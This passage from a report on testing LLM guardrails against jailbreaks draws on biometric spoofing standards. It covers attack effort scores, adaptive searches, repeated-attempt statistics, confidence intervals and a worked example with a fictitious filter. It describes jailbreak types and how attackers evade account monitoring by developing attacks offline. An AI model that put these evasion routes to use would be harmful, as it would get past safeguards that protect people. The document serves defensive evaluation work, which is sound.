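Adding the scores for the two phases together, as Common Criteria does, would give the search program 10 and the reusable prompt only 7. But the reusable prompt is more dangerous once it is in circulation. Anyone with a copy can use it for 100 different requests in an afternoon, while the search program would need about 70,000 queries and $2,000. Guardrail testers should therefore publish a score for each phase instead of the sum.

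A tester could group species for the worst-species rule by finding score if the attack is still private and by repeating score if it is public. Scores of 0 to 4 might count as low effort, 5 to 9 as medium and 10 or more as high. The tester would then report the highest pass guardrail rate (PGR) in each group, so that a failure against a month-long expert attack would not hide how the filter performs against simple ones.

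### How the scale compares with measured expert hours

The closest existing measurement for guardrails is the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the Institute's testers found one in every system they examined, but the time they needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

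*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Institute, described an increase in the time an attack needed from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. This is impressive progress, but it barely changes the score on the biometric scales. In the Common Criteria table, both times score 0 because the shortest step is a day. In the draft scale above, they differ by one point. A guardrail report should therefore state the measured time next to the points.

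The time an attack takes also varies with the type of request. Davies reported about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A single rating for a whole service would have to use the 10-minute figure, because the rating depends on the easiest attack, and would not show the stronger protection against biological misuse. A separate rating for each subject would be more useful to the operator. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributed the gains in protection to engineering investment.

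Expert time is only one factor. Two jailbreaks that each take seven hours to find could need very different numbers of queries, which affects how likely account monitoring is to catch the attacker. The time needed also depends on the experts. A team that has spent years attacking earlier models already knows many techniques, so a newcomer would probably need longer. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the correct result is "more than 40 hours", which is a weaker claim than that no jailbreak exists.

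GlobalPlatform is working on a broader rating for software attacks. O'Donoghue outlines three levels of resistance:

- low, against attackers with little expertise on the target, limited time and public tools
- medium, against those with significant expertise on the target, limited time and tools they have made or adapted themselves
- advanced, against those with high expertise and significant time

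These levels resemble the time and skill rows of the draft scale, but they have no equivalent of reach.

### What publication does to a score

One objection to any such scale is that an expert's attack becomes easy to copy once it is published. Common Criteria warns about this in its fingerprint examples, where most of the points are for finding the attack. If publication removed all of those points from the example above, the fake finger's score would fall from 22 to 4, and the fingerprint reader would lose its rating even though it had not changed.

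The same problem affects what testers are expected to try. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) pointed out that, under the Common Criteria evaluation manual, evaluators at the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis are not expected to know specific conference papers or detailed university theses. Real attackers can read these freely. Ruiz Gualda added that laboratories find it especially hard to keep up when attackers have free access to the product, as they do with a public chatbot.

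Publishing an attack probably matters more for guardrails than for fingerprint readers, because copying a jailbreak doesn't take the work of making a new fake fingerprint for each victim. A separate score for the effort of repeating an attack accounts for this as long as testers know the attack is public. If it circulates privately, they will keep rating it as needing a lot of effort when many people already have it.

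### When AI tools replace expertise

Software has already made some biometric attacks easier. The FIDO Alliance's requirements put sophisticated deepfake videos in Level C, but in August 2023 the Alliance added simpler deepfakes to Levels A and B. A video made with an inexpensive tool that animates a face from a single photo is now a Level A attack, which by definition takes a layman less than a day.

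Jailbreaking is even easier to automate, because language models can write the prompts themselves. Suppose an AI agent finds the reusable prompt from the example above. Its user works for less than an hour and needs only enough skill to adapt published tools. The agent sends 20,000 queries and costs $300. The finding score drops from 7 to 4, and the attack moves from medium to low effort.

The rule of keeping the lowest score covers this case only if the tester has tried the lower-scoring route. A laboratory that uses only human experts would report 7. Guardrail tests should therefore include at least one automated attacker and record which model it used, since a stronger model may lower the score further. Evaluators of conventional software face the same issue, and O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic in estimating how long an attack takes.

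### Disagreement between raters

Attack potential scores are less precise than they look, because many of the points are matters of judgment. In the fake-finger example, the raters chose values between the steps of the table, giving 5 points for knowledge that was nearly "sensitive" and 6 for access that was nearly "difficult". With the full values of 7 and 10, the total would have been 28 instead of 22, and the fingerprint reader would have been rated as resisting Enhanced-Basic attackers instead of only Basic ones.

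Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also disputes the definitions, in comments left throughout the CEN draft. It objects that the definition of an expert seems to include anyone who owns a specialised tool. It also asks what "affordable" equipment means when an attacker can pay a public service to make a sophisticated mask. Finally, it points out that time and expertise are linked, so the two factors may partly count the same effort twice.

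Totals from different schemes are not comparable. A score of 22 means resistance to Basic attackers in the fingerprint guidance but to Enhanced-Basic attackers in the smart-card method. The two schemes also assign different points to each factor.

Giving raters a common starting point can reduce disagreement. Biometrics iTC, a technical community that writes Common Criteria test documents for biometrics, suggests a rating for each test item. Evaluators may change the rating, but they must report and justify the change. Guardrail testers could do the same with a public set of scored examples. They also have an advantage over biometric raters, because a test program can log queries, computing use and working time automatically. Raters would then mainly have to judge the attacker's skill and knowledge of the filter, which two people could score independently.

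### Re-rating and its limits

Biometric evaluators re-rate attacks from time to time as the attacks change. The FIDO Alliance expects attacks to move to lower levels as knowledge of them spreads, and plans to update its requirements to match. It has issued a new version in most years since 2019, and the 2023 change to deepfakes shows that the process works.

Yearly revisions would be too slow for guardrails, because a jailbreak can spread within a day of its discovery. Testers should re-rate an attack as soon as it is published. This takes little work if finding the attack and repeating it have separate scores, because the tester has already measured how hard it is to repeat. A better AI attacker is more of a problem, since it could lower the finding scores of many attacks at once, and the tester would have to run those searches again.

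An attack's score can also rise. The operator of a hosted guardrail can block a known attack within hours, while a fingerprint reader may need new hardware to do the same. An attacker then has to find a variation that works, so the old score for repeating the attack no longer applies. But the new score does not show how well the changed filter stops the attack. Only another test can show that, which raises the separate question of when a certificate should expire.

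## Testing with attackers who adapt and try repeatedly

A fake finger that fails at first may work after the attacker changes the mixture or learns to press more gently. Test results therefore depend on how long the tester is allowed to keep adjusting an attack and how many tries each attack gets. Biometric programmes limit both, partly because every try takes a person's time. Changing and resending a prompt takes much less effort, so a guardrail test needs different limits.

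### How far biometric testers may adapt

ISO/IEC include a clause in Part 3 on iterative testing to identify effective fakes. They also warn that a tester who practises and learns which materials and ways of presenting them work best could raise a species' APCER. A low APCER may therefore just mean the tester stopped early.

Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes a two-phase test for phone makers. In the first phase, called calibration, the tester looks for the weakest point of the face or fingerprint lock. For a face lock, the tester might curve a printed photo to suggest depth, change the lighting or turn the phone sideways. The tester also moves the fake around the camera in steps of 10 degrees and notes where the phone unlocks. The position that unlocks the phone most reliably becomes the calibrated position for that species, or type of fake.

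In the second phase, the tester enrols at least 10 people and makes at least 10 attempts on each enrolment from the calibrated position. Only these attempts count towards the spoof acceptance rate, Android's counterpart of IAPAR:

spoof acceptance rate = successful unlocks ÷ (enrolments × attempts per enrolment)

Guardrail testers should copy this separation, because searching for the best attack also finds lucky ones. Suppose a tester tries 200 versions of an attack on ten harmful requests each, and every version has a true success rate of 5%. By chance, about two versions will succeed on three or more of their ten requests. A tester who reported the best score would publish a rate of at least 30%. If the tester instead reran the best version on 100 new requests, the result would probably be close to 5%.

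The FIDO Alliance lets the laboratory adapt which fakes it makes, whereas Android's calibration mostly adjusts how the tester presents a fake. Four of FIDO's eight harder species must suit the product's underlying technology, so the laboratory needs access to the product before it chooses them.

### Whether to show the vendor the attacks first

FIDO laboratories send the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials well before the test. The FIDO Alliance does not give a reason, but this lets the vendor point out a fake that falls outside the agreed scope and makes it less likely to dispute the result later. But the vendor could also tune its detector to the 14 recipes. That takes some work, since its staff have to make the fakes and present them to a sensor, and the laboratory will use fakes of other people.

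Tuning a guardrail is much easier because a vendor can automatically turn a text recipe into training data. The filter might then do very well in the test but fail against a slightly different version of the recipe.

A reasonable compromise is to disclose published attack methods, which a competent vendor should already know, and withhold the tailored attacks and harmful requests until the results are final. The vendor would then receive the full logs and could challenge individual successes. The vendor could not object in advance, but running each attack without the guardrail removes most invalid ones.

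The tester can also check for tuning by preparing two versions of a disclosed method and showing the vendor only one. If the filter lets through 2% of attacks using the version the vendor saw and 20% of those using the other, and both versions worked equally well without the guardrail, the vendor has probably fitted the filter to the examples.

### Attempts, transactions and rate limits

FIDO defines an attempt as a single presentation of a finger or face for comparison, and a transaction as one or more attempts, ending when the system accepts or rejects the user. A transaction should take no more than 30 seconds, and the vendor sets the maximum number of attempts. In an attack test, the tester keeps presenting the fake until it matches or the attempts run out.

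FIDO's IAPAR therefore already includes some repetition. Android counts single attempts and excludes those in which the phone could not collect enough data. If a fake has a 5% chance of being accepted on each attempt and a transaction allows three independent attempts, its chance per transaction is about 14%. The same phone could therefore meet a 7% limit per attempt but miss a 7% limit per transaction. ISO/IEC accept either unit, so the test report has to state which one the laboratory used.

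Guardrail testers could define an attempt as one conversation, whether it contains one prompt or 20, and a transaction as all the attempts at one harmful request within a stated budget. They should also record the number of prompts in each conversation, because a long conversation gives the filter many chances to catch the attack.

Many devices limit how often a user can fail. FIDO recommends switching these rate limits off for biometric tests, again without giving a reason. The reason is probably that the limits would interrupt the test. A laboratory makes 10 transactions with each of 14 fakes, or 140 attacks on each enrolled person. If the phone asked for a PIN after five failures, the laboratory would learn little about how well the phone detects attacks.

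Deployed systems need to limit repeated attempts. FIDO allows at most five transactions in remote face verification, where a person proves their identity by matching a selfie to an identity document.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* fail. With an IAPAR of 7%, the chance of at least one success in five transactions is 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%.

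| Success rate per try | 5 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

An attack success rate of 0.1% per attempt would be excellent for a phone that falls back to a PIN after five tries. At the same rate, an attacker who can send 1,000 prompts to a chat service will probably succeed at least once.

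FIDO uses the same formula when a user enrols several fingers, since each extra fingerprint gives a stranger another chance to match. If the false accept rate is 1 in 50,000 per finger, a phone can store up to five fingerprints without the combined rate exceeding the limit of 1 in 10,000.

The FIDO Alliance also limits the total risk from guessing. Its draft *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026) requires that, at the lowest security level, the false accept rate multiplied by the number of allowed attempts stay below 0.017 for the first 6.4 days. A biometric reader with a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore allow almost 170 attempts in that period.

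That budget is based on an attacker whose friends try their own fingers, with no one using a fake. A fake with a 7% success rate would almost certainly succeed within 170 independent tries. The Alliance itself calls the limits "way too lax" and recommends stricter ones, such as switching to another login method after the 16th failure. Even within 16 tries, the fake would have a 69% chance of succeeding. Operators need to base rate limits on the success rate of real attacks.

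#### Why tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that earlier tries don't affect later ones. Neither is usually true for jailbreaks. Some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others, and an attacker who reads the refusals can improve the next prompt. The service may also respond by blocking the account.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with the first problem by giving each request its own unknown success probability, which can greatly change the result. Suppose attack X always works on 10 of 100 requests and never on the other 90, while attack Y has a 7% chance of working on every request.

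| | One try per request | Five tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 10% | 10% |
| Attack Y | 7% | 30% |

X looks more dangerous than Y after one try, but less dangerous after five. From X's average of 10%, the formula would predict 41% after five tries, but X does no better with repeated tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal in real tests, where changing the number and arrangement of attempts swapped the order of two attacks. A tester applying the worst-species rule could therefore name a different worst species depending on how many tries each attack gets.

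Tests on AI agents also show that repeated attempts are not independent. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute found that repeating its attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If attempts were independent and each had a 57% chance of success, two would have given 82%. Most of the extra attempts probably went to tasks on which the attack was unlikely to succeed.

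When requests differ in difficulty but nothing changes between tries, the formula gives an upper limit on the average success rate. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit. The tester should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 tries instead of extrapolating from the first try.

#### What random sampling adds

An LLM usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and give a harmful answer to it the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that a model could do this at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. A fingerprint reader's results also vary, because nobody presses a fake fingerprint in exactly the same way twice.

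How much repetition helps an attacker depends on the type of guardrail. An ordinary input classifier gives the same prompt the same score every time, apart from small technical variations. If it blocks a prompt, the attacker has to change the text because resending it achieves nothing. If it passes the prompt, each repetition gives the model another chance to answer. An output filter checks a different answer each time and may miss one of them. Testers should therefore report results for repeated prompts separately from results for altered ones.

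Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, 100 failed attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when an LLM evaluated the answers. The study does not establish how many of the extra successes are real, since repeated sampling may also produce incoherent answers that the evaluator accepts. A second judge or a person should confirm each success before it is counted.

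### How much of the work a machine can do

ISO/IEC state that automated testing is "often not an option" for presentation attack detection. A detector may use extra sensors, for example to measure properties of skin, and a stored fingerprint image does not include those measurements. Recording and replaying all the signals together is generally impractical, so people have to present the fakes by hand. In a FIDO test, 2,100 attack transactions of up to 30 seconds each can take 17.5 hours, plus the time needed to make 210 fakes.

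A script can send 2,100 prompts to a guardrail in minutes, and an LLM can score the answers. This automation is the largest practical difference between guardrail tests and biometric spoofing tests. Testers can observe what happens after 1,000 tries, which a biometric laboratory could rarely do. They can also use a program to alter a failed prompt and try again thousands of times. Attackers can use the same programs, so a test that tries each prompt once omits the repeated attempts they can easily make.

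Automation helps less with inventing attacks. A search program explores only the changes that its attacking model can generate, and people still find methods that programs miss. Automated scoring also needs human checks. The tester's skill therefore matters in both fields, and guardrail testing differs from biometric testing mainly in how easily attacks can be repeated and varied.

Many defences that do well on fixed tests fail once attackers tailor their attacks to the defence, as researchers found years ago with image classifiers and have since found with LLM safeguards. For example, the likelihood filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested stopped every fixed-string prompt but none of the prompts from the genetic search.

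The US standards agency NIST draws a similar conclusion from tests of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection aimed at AI agents. It advises making evaluations adaptive because testers can find new weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks. NIST also helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The competition shows what many persistent attackers can achieve, but it does not show how much a guardrail would have helped, because it tested agents rather than separate filters.

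### A fixed set and an adaptive search

Adaptive testing makes products harder to compare, because each one faces different attacks. Common Criteria evaluators of biometric systems deal with this by testing in two parts. They first run every item in a public "toolbox" of fakes without changes. Common Criteria's *Biometric PAD Toolbox Overview* (2022) requires three people, three fakes of each person and ten presentations of each fake. If a fake matches at most once in ten presentations, it has not defeated the system. If it matches twice, the evaluator makes ten more presentations, and a third match means the product fails.

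Products that pass then undergo penetration testing, which must finish within a week. The evaluator picks the fakes that came closest to succeeding, or better-quality ones if none came close. They may then improve how they make the fakes, copy different people or practise presenting them, with no limit on the number of fakes or presentations. The improved fakes must take about as much money and time to make as the originals, which keeps the attack at the same level of effort.

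CEN's *Requirements for biometric products* also has separate procedures for evaluating functionality and resistance to attack. A guardrail test could use a similar two-part design, with the following changes as a proposal:

| | Fixed set | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare products | Find this product's weaknesses |
| Attacks | The same for every product | Any variation, combination or new method |
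| Harmful requests | The same for every product | One group for searching, a fresh group for measuring |
| Limit | Same number of tries per request | Stated hours, queries, computing cost and accounts |
| Main result | PGR and ASR for each species after 1, 10 and 100 tries | Success rate of the best attack, with the effort spent |

The fixed set should contain ready-made attacks, since a search program would produce different prompts for each product. The adaptive search can start with the species that did best in the fixed set. Part of the budget should go to unrelated methods, because the fixed set may not test the product's worst weakness.

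For example, a laboratory might allow 40 expert hours, 50,000 queries and $2,000 of computing. The most successful species in the fixed set succeeds on 3% of requests after one try. During the search, a tester improves it until it works on 14 of 40 practice requests, or 35%. The tester then freezes that version and runs it once on each of 100 fresh requests, and it succeeds on 22. The laboratory should publish the 3% from the fixed set and the 22% from the search, along with the number of tries and the budget spent. The 35% is probably inflated because the tester chose the version that did best on those practice requests.

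The report should also state when the tester found the best attack. An attack found in the third hour is more worrying than one found in the 39th. If success rates were still rising when the budget ran out, a longer search would probably have found a better attack.

Two Common Criteria rules would need changing. One requires a completely new species of attack instrument to enter the toolbox before testers can use it. The process typically takes no more than two weeks and keeps evaluations consistent, but for guardrails it would delay the discoveries the search is meant to produce. Testers should be free to use a new method at once and add it to the fixed set later.

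The other rule is that a product fails only if the evaluator can reproduce the attack reliably. This prevents a single fluke from deciding the result. But someone who gets one complete harmful answer from a chatbot can save and share it without repeating the attack. A guardrail report should therefore list confirmed one-off successes as well as the success rate of the best repeatable attack.

The results of an attack search will still depend on the team, so a buyer can compare two products fairly only if similar teams attacked both with the same budget. Running the same version of an automated attacker against every product would give a common baseline, although a human team might do much better than the automated attacker against one of them.

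### What account bans and monitoring change

An attacker locked out by a phone's rate limit cannot easily get another phone with the victim's fingerprint enrolled, but an attacker banned from an LLM service can switch to another account. If an attack has a 0.1% chance per try and the service bans an account after 20 tries, one account gives the attacker about a 2% chance. With 50 accounts, the attacker has 1,000 tries and a 63% chance if the tries are independent. The ban still helps, because opening 50 accounts takes time and perhaps money, but the protection depends on how hard new accounts are to obtain.

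Strict bans also affect legitimate users. Suppose a service bans anyone whose requests the filter flags three times. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a user who sends 1,000 legitimate requests can expect about five false flags and, if those flags are independent, has an 88% chance of being banned. With a rate of 0.05%, the chance falls to about 1.4%. A service therefore needs a very low false positive rate before it can ban accounts after only a few flags. Even then, users in a field such as chemistry may collect flags much faster than average.

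Monitoring a service may not reveal any of an attacker's failed attempts. If a filter's weights are public, an attacker can test thousands of prompts on a private computer and send only the finished attack to the service. Attackers can also develop prompts on a similar open model, although these may not work on the target.

A test of the whole service should cover both situations. In one run, the tester develops the attack entirely on the live service, using a fixed number of accounts, and records how many the operator bans and when. In the other, the tester develops the attack with monitoring off, then sends it from new accounts with monitoring on. If the tester fails in the first run but succeeds in the second, monitoring can stop people who experiment on the service but not those who arrive with a working attack.

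## Choosing sample sizes and pass marks: a worked test

After choosing its attacks and collecting legitimate requests, a laboratory must decide how many of each to run and how many errors a product can make and still pass. The FIDO Alliance has published sample sizes and pass marks for biometrics, and the reasoning behind them applies to guardrails better than the numbers do.

### FIDO's trial counts and limits

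The FIDO Alliance requires 14 species of fake, each copied from 15 people, and 10 transactions with every fake:

14 species × 15 people × 10 transactions = 2,100 attacks

Each species therefore gets 150 attacks. The stricter level limits IAPAR to 7%, so the product may accept at most 10 of them. The looser level limits it to 15%, so the product may accept at most 22. Products for remote face verification must meet the 7% limit on every species and also accept no more than 4% of attacks across all species, or 84 of the 2,100.

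These figures have changed. A January 2018 draft required rates below 20% on most species and below 50% on all of them. In 2021, FIDO cut the number of people from 25 to 15 and raised the number of harder species from six to eight, so laboratories now test more types of fake but learn less about each. The limits probably reflect what vendors could achieve as much as how much risk the Alliance would tolerate.

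FIDO's rules make vendors leave a margin for chance on false rejects, which affect convenience, but not on attacks, which affect security. For false rejects, the laboratory draws subjects at random from its test crew, allowing repeats, then draws transactions from each subject and calculates the false reject rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. The 80th percentile of the results must be under 5%, or under 7% at the levels that require only 25 subjects. For attacks, the laboratory just counts successes. FIDO still expects vendors to aim well below the limits, because results vary from one test to the next.

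### What 10 errors in 150 can show

A product that accepts 10 of 150 fakes has a measured rate of 6.7%. Its true rate, the share it would accept over an endless series of such attacks, could be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For proportions, the Wilson interval works well:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

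Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of independent trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 errors in 150, the interval runs from 3.7% to 11.8%, so the true rate could be well above the 7% limit.

The next table gives the chance that a product meets the limit of 10 errors, assuming that all trials are independent.

| True rate on each species | Chance of passing one species | Chance of passing all 14 |
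|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 92% |
| 5% | 87% | 14% |
| 7% | 52% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 11% | almost zero |

A product with one weak species, at a true error rate of 10%, has an 11% chance of passing. A product with a true rate of 5% on every species is within the limit but would usually fail, because it could exceed the maximum by chance on any of the 14 species. If FIDO applied an 80% upper bound to attacks as well, the maximum would fall from 10 errors to 7. A 95% bound would allow only 5.

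Many researchers use a simpler interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval on simulated LLM evaluations. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method also gives absurd answers for rare events. For one success in 50 attacks, the range is −1.9% to 5.9%, and for no successes it shrinks to a single point at zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

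Published guardrail results often come from small samples. Wang and colleagues used GuardReasoner and WildGuard as output filters against 100 GCG attacks and measured an ASR of 4% for GuardReasoner and 5% for WildGuard, a difference of one attack. The Wilson interval for 4 in 100 runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so neither result shows that the true rate is below 7%.

### When no attack succeeds

A clean result also leaves some uncertainty. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such luck would have only a 5% chance:

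(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if n attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n. After 150 failed attacks, the bound is 2%. At the 80% confidence level that FIDO uses, the numerator is 1.61 instead of 3.

By this rule, the face-recognition product's record of no errors in BixeLab's 100 attacks is less impressive. If the laboratory divided the attacks evenly among its four species, it ran 25 per species, and the upper bound on the error rate for each is about 12%.

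A tester needs about 3,000 independent attacks without a success to show that an ASR is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. Each species needs this many attacks, so, as ISO/IEC note, the total number of attacks grows in proportion to the number of species.

### Why ten tries with one fake are not ten trials

Suppose a reader accepts fakes in 10 of 150 attempts. One excellent cast may have succeeded on all 10 of its tries, or ten different casts may have succeeded once each. The laboratory learns much less about how the next cast would do in the first case. ISO/IEC accordingly state that the uncertainty for a species depends on how many artefacts and individuals the laboratory tested.

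Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tries with each fake. The correlation ρ is 0 if tries with the same fake are no more alike than tries with different fakes, and 1 if they always give the same result. Dividing the number of tries by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With 10 tries per fake and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 150 tries are equivalent to about 41 independent trials. The interval around 10 errors in 150 tries then widens to 2.2% to 18.7%.

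FIDO allows for this when a product makes no false rejects. With 25 subjects making 10 transactions each, it counts 25 trials instead of 250, which gives an upper bound of 1.61/25, or 6.4%. It makes no similar allowance for attacks.

LLM tests have the same problem when several prompts share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a benchmark that generates many variants of a school maths problem from one template. Over repeated draws, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one variant of each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants of each of 10 templates. 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Grouping mattered much less on programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where ρ was about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for the maths templates.

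Jailbreak tests are probably closer to the maths example. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards, the harmful request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether the genetic search succeeded. A tester can estimate ρ in a pilot with other requests and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. When Qiu did this on the maths and programming benchmarks, coverage returned to between 93% and 98% for scores based on single attempts, but was as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Testers need the second measure to assess persistent attackers, but they should treat its intervals with more caution.

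The design effect also limits how much precision repetition can add. However often a tester repeats each attack, the effective number of independent trials never exceeds the number of requests divided by ρ. With a ρ of 0.5, 100 requests are equivalent to at most 200 independent trials. Trying 200 different requests once each gives the same precision with far fewer prompts.

### Fixing the threshold and reporting both errors

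A detection error trade-off curve plots the share of attacks that a detector misses against the share of honest uses it blocks, with one point for each threshold. Readers can then see how many more honest uses a stricter threshold would block.

BPCER at a set APCER reports one point on this curve. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch, 2020) defines BPCER10 and BPCER20 as the share of honest uses blocked when the detector misses 10% and 5% of attacks. *FD-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) also uses BPCER at a low APCER, for a detector of morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces. It also gives the equal error rate, the point where both errors are the same, which averaged 1.85% on one collection of images and 6.12% on another. The equal error rate is useful for comparing algorithms, but few operators would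 choose a threshold just because the two errors match there.

Guardrail developers often fix the false refusal rate instead. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and then measured how well they resisted attack. This suits a busy service with a firm limit on how many users it can turn away, while a certifier with a security requirement would more naturally fix the attack success rate. Either way, the test report should give the threshold, both error rates, and the error rates at a few nearby thresholds.

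For a complete biometric system, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) is the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate. Rathgeb and colleagues calculated an early version for a commercial face-recognition system attacked with make-up that imitates another person's face. They used the false non-match rate, the share of genuine comparisons that fail, instead of the false reject rate.

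| Ordinary impostors matched | Make-up attacks accepted | Genuine comparisons failed | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0% | 6.27% | 6.27% |
| 0.01% | 2.10% | 0.08% | 2.19% |
| 0.1% | 6.31% | 0.03% | 6.34% |

The middle setting has the lowest RIAPAR and is probably the best compromise. The strictest setting accepted no attacks and the loosest accepted 6.3% of them, yet their RIAPAR values are almost the same. RIAPAR is a sum that gives equal weight to rejected owners and successful impostors, so it should always appear beside its two parts.

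A broader composite can be even more misleading. Wang and colleagues rank guardrails by averaging five scores, including delay and memory use. Prompt Guard comes first, largely because it is small and fast, although it let through an average of 59.7% of attacks.

### A guardrail test from start to finish

Suppose a vendor submits Lintel, a fictitious input filter for a chat service whose policy forbids help with fraud. Lintel gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score reaches the threshold. All the numbers in this example are invented. The laboratory writes down its plan before the test:

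- **Item under test:** one version of Lintel in front of one version of a model, with the threshold at 0.80
- **Attacks:** six species, each applied to the same 100 harmful requests, with three attacks per request, for a total of 1,800
- **Legitimate requests:** 4,000 ordinary requests from 4,000 users, and 400 from people who work in fraud prevention
- **Pass marks:** an ASR below 7% for every species, and fewer than 5% of ordinary requests denied by the filter or the model

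The laboratory takes both percentages from FIDO but applies them to the upper end of a 95% interval instead of using a plain count for attacks.

The laboratory first sends each candidate attack to the model without the filter and keeps only those that produce a harmful answer. A pilot with other requests gives a ρ of 0.5. With three attacks per request, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 300 attacks of each species provide as much information as 150 independent trials. An automated judge grades the answers, and people check every answer it flags as harmful and a sample of the rest from each species.

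| Species | Effort | PGR | ASR | 95% interval for ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reusable prompt | Low | 3/300 (1.0%) | 2/300 (0.7%) | 0.1–3.7% |
| Disguised request | Low | 10/300 (3.3%) | 6/300 (2.0%) | 0.7–5.7% |
| Rarely supported language | Low | 12/300 (4.0%) | 8/300 (2.7%) | 1.0–6.7% |
| Automated search | Medium | 9/300 (3.0%) | 3/300 (1.0%) | 0.2–4.2% |
| Rewriting by an LLM | Medium | 24/300 (8.0%) | 15/300 (5.0%) | 2.5–9.7% |
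| Multi-turn conversation | Medium | 36/300 (12.0%) | 27/300 (9.0%) | 5.4–14.7% |

The ASR is lower than the PGR because the model does not always give the harmful answer a second time.

Lintel blocks 24 of the 4,000 ordinary requests, an FPR of 0.6% (interval 0.4% to 0.9%). The model refuses another 36, so the service denies 60, or 1.5%. Lintel also blocks 20 of the 400 fraud-prevention requests (5.0%).

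The guardrail fails the test. All three low-effort species meet the pass mark, but the multi-turn attacks succeed 9.0% of the time. Rewriting by an LLM also fails, although its measured rate of 5.0% would pass on a plain count. Across all 1,800 attacks, the ASR is 3.4%, which would meet FIDO's 4% limit for the total.

#### Turning the fail into a pass

The vendor asks what would happen at other thresholds. The laboratory logged every score, so it can work out the results for stricter settings without rerunning the test, by counting as blocked the attacks that a stricter filter would have stopped. It cannot do this for looser settings, because the model never answered the attacks that the filter blocked.

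| Threshold | ASR of worst species | 95% interval | FPR, ordinary requests | All denied ordinary requests | ASR plus denied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.0% | 5.4–14.7% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 10.5% | Fail |
| 0.65 | 5.0% | 2.5–9.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% | Fail |
| 0.50 | 2.7% | 1.0–6.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 6.0% | Pass |
| 0.35 | 1.3% | 0.4–4.7% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 8.5% | Fail |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 turns the fail into a pass. This setting also has the lowest sum of the two errors, the counterpart of RIAPAR. But Lintel would wrongly block 2.5% of ordinary requests instead of 0.6%, and 17% of requests from people who work in fraud prevention instead of 5%.

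FIDO's 5% limit may suit a phone, whose owner can try again or enter a PIN, but it is too lenient for most chat services. The production classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged only 0.05% of traffic. If the chat operator in this example required an FPR below 1%, none of the four settings would pass, and the vendor would have to improve the filter itself.

The pass at 0.50 also needs confirming, because the laboratory chose that threshold after seeing the results and 8 successes in 300 is the most the rule allows. The laboratory should repeat the test at 0.50 with fresh requests. Attackers would also adapt to the stricter filter, so any adaptive search has to start again.

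#### Was the test large enough?

With the same three attacks for each request, a filter with a true ASR of 3% on one species would pass that species only about half the time in a test of 100 requests, but about 88% of the time in a test of 200. Judging by the upper end of the interval therefore gives the vendor of a good filter a reason to pay for a larger test. Under a plain count, the vendor of a weak filter is better off with a small test, because luck affects the result more.

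### Pass marks that depend on harm

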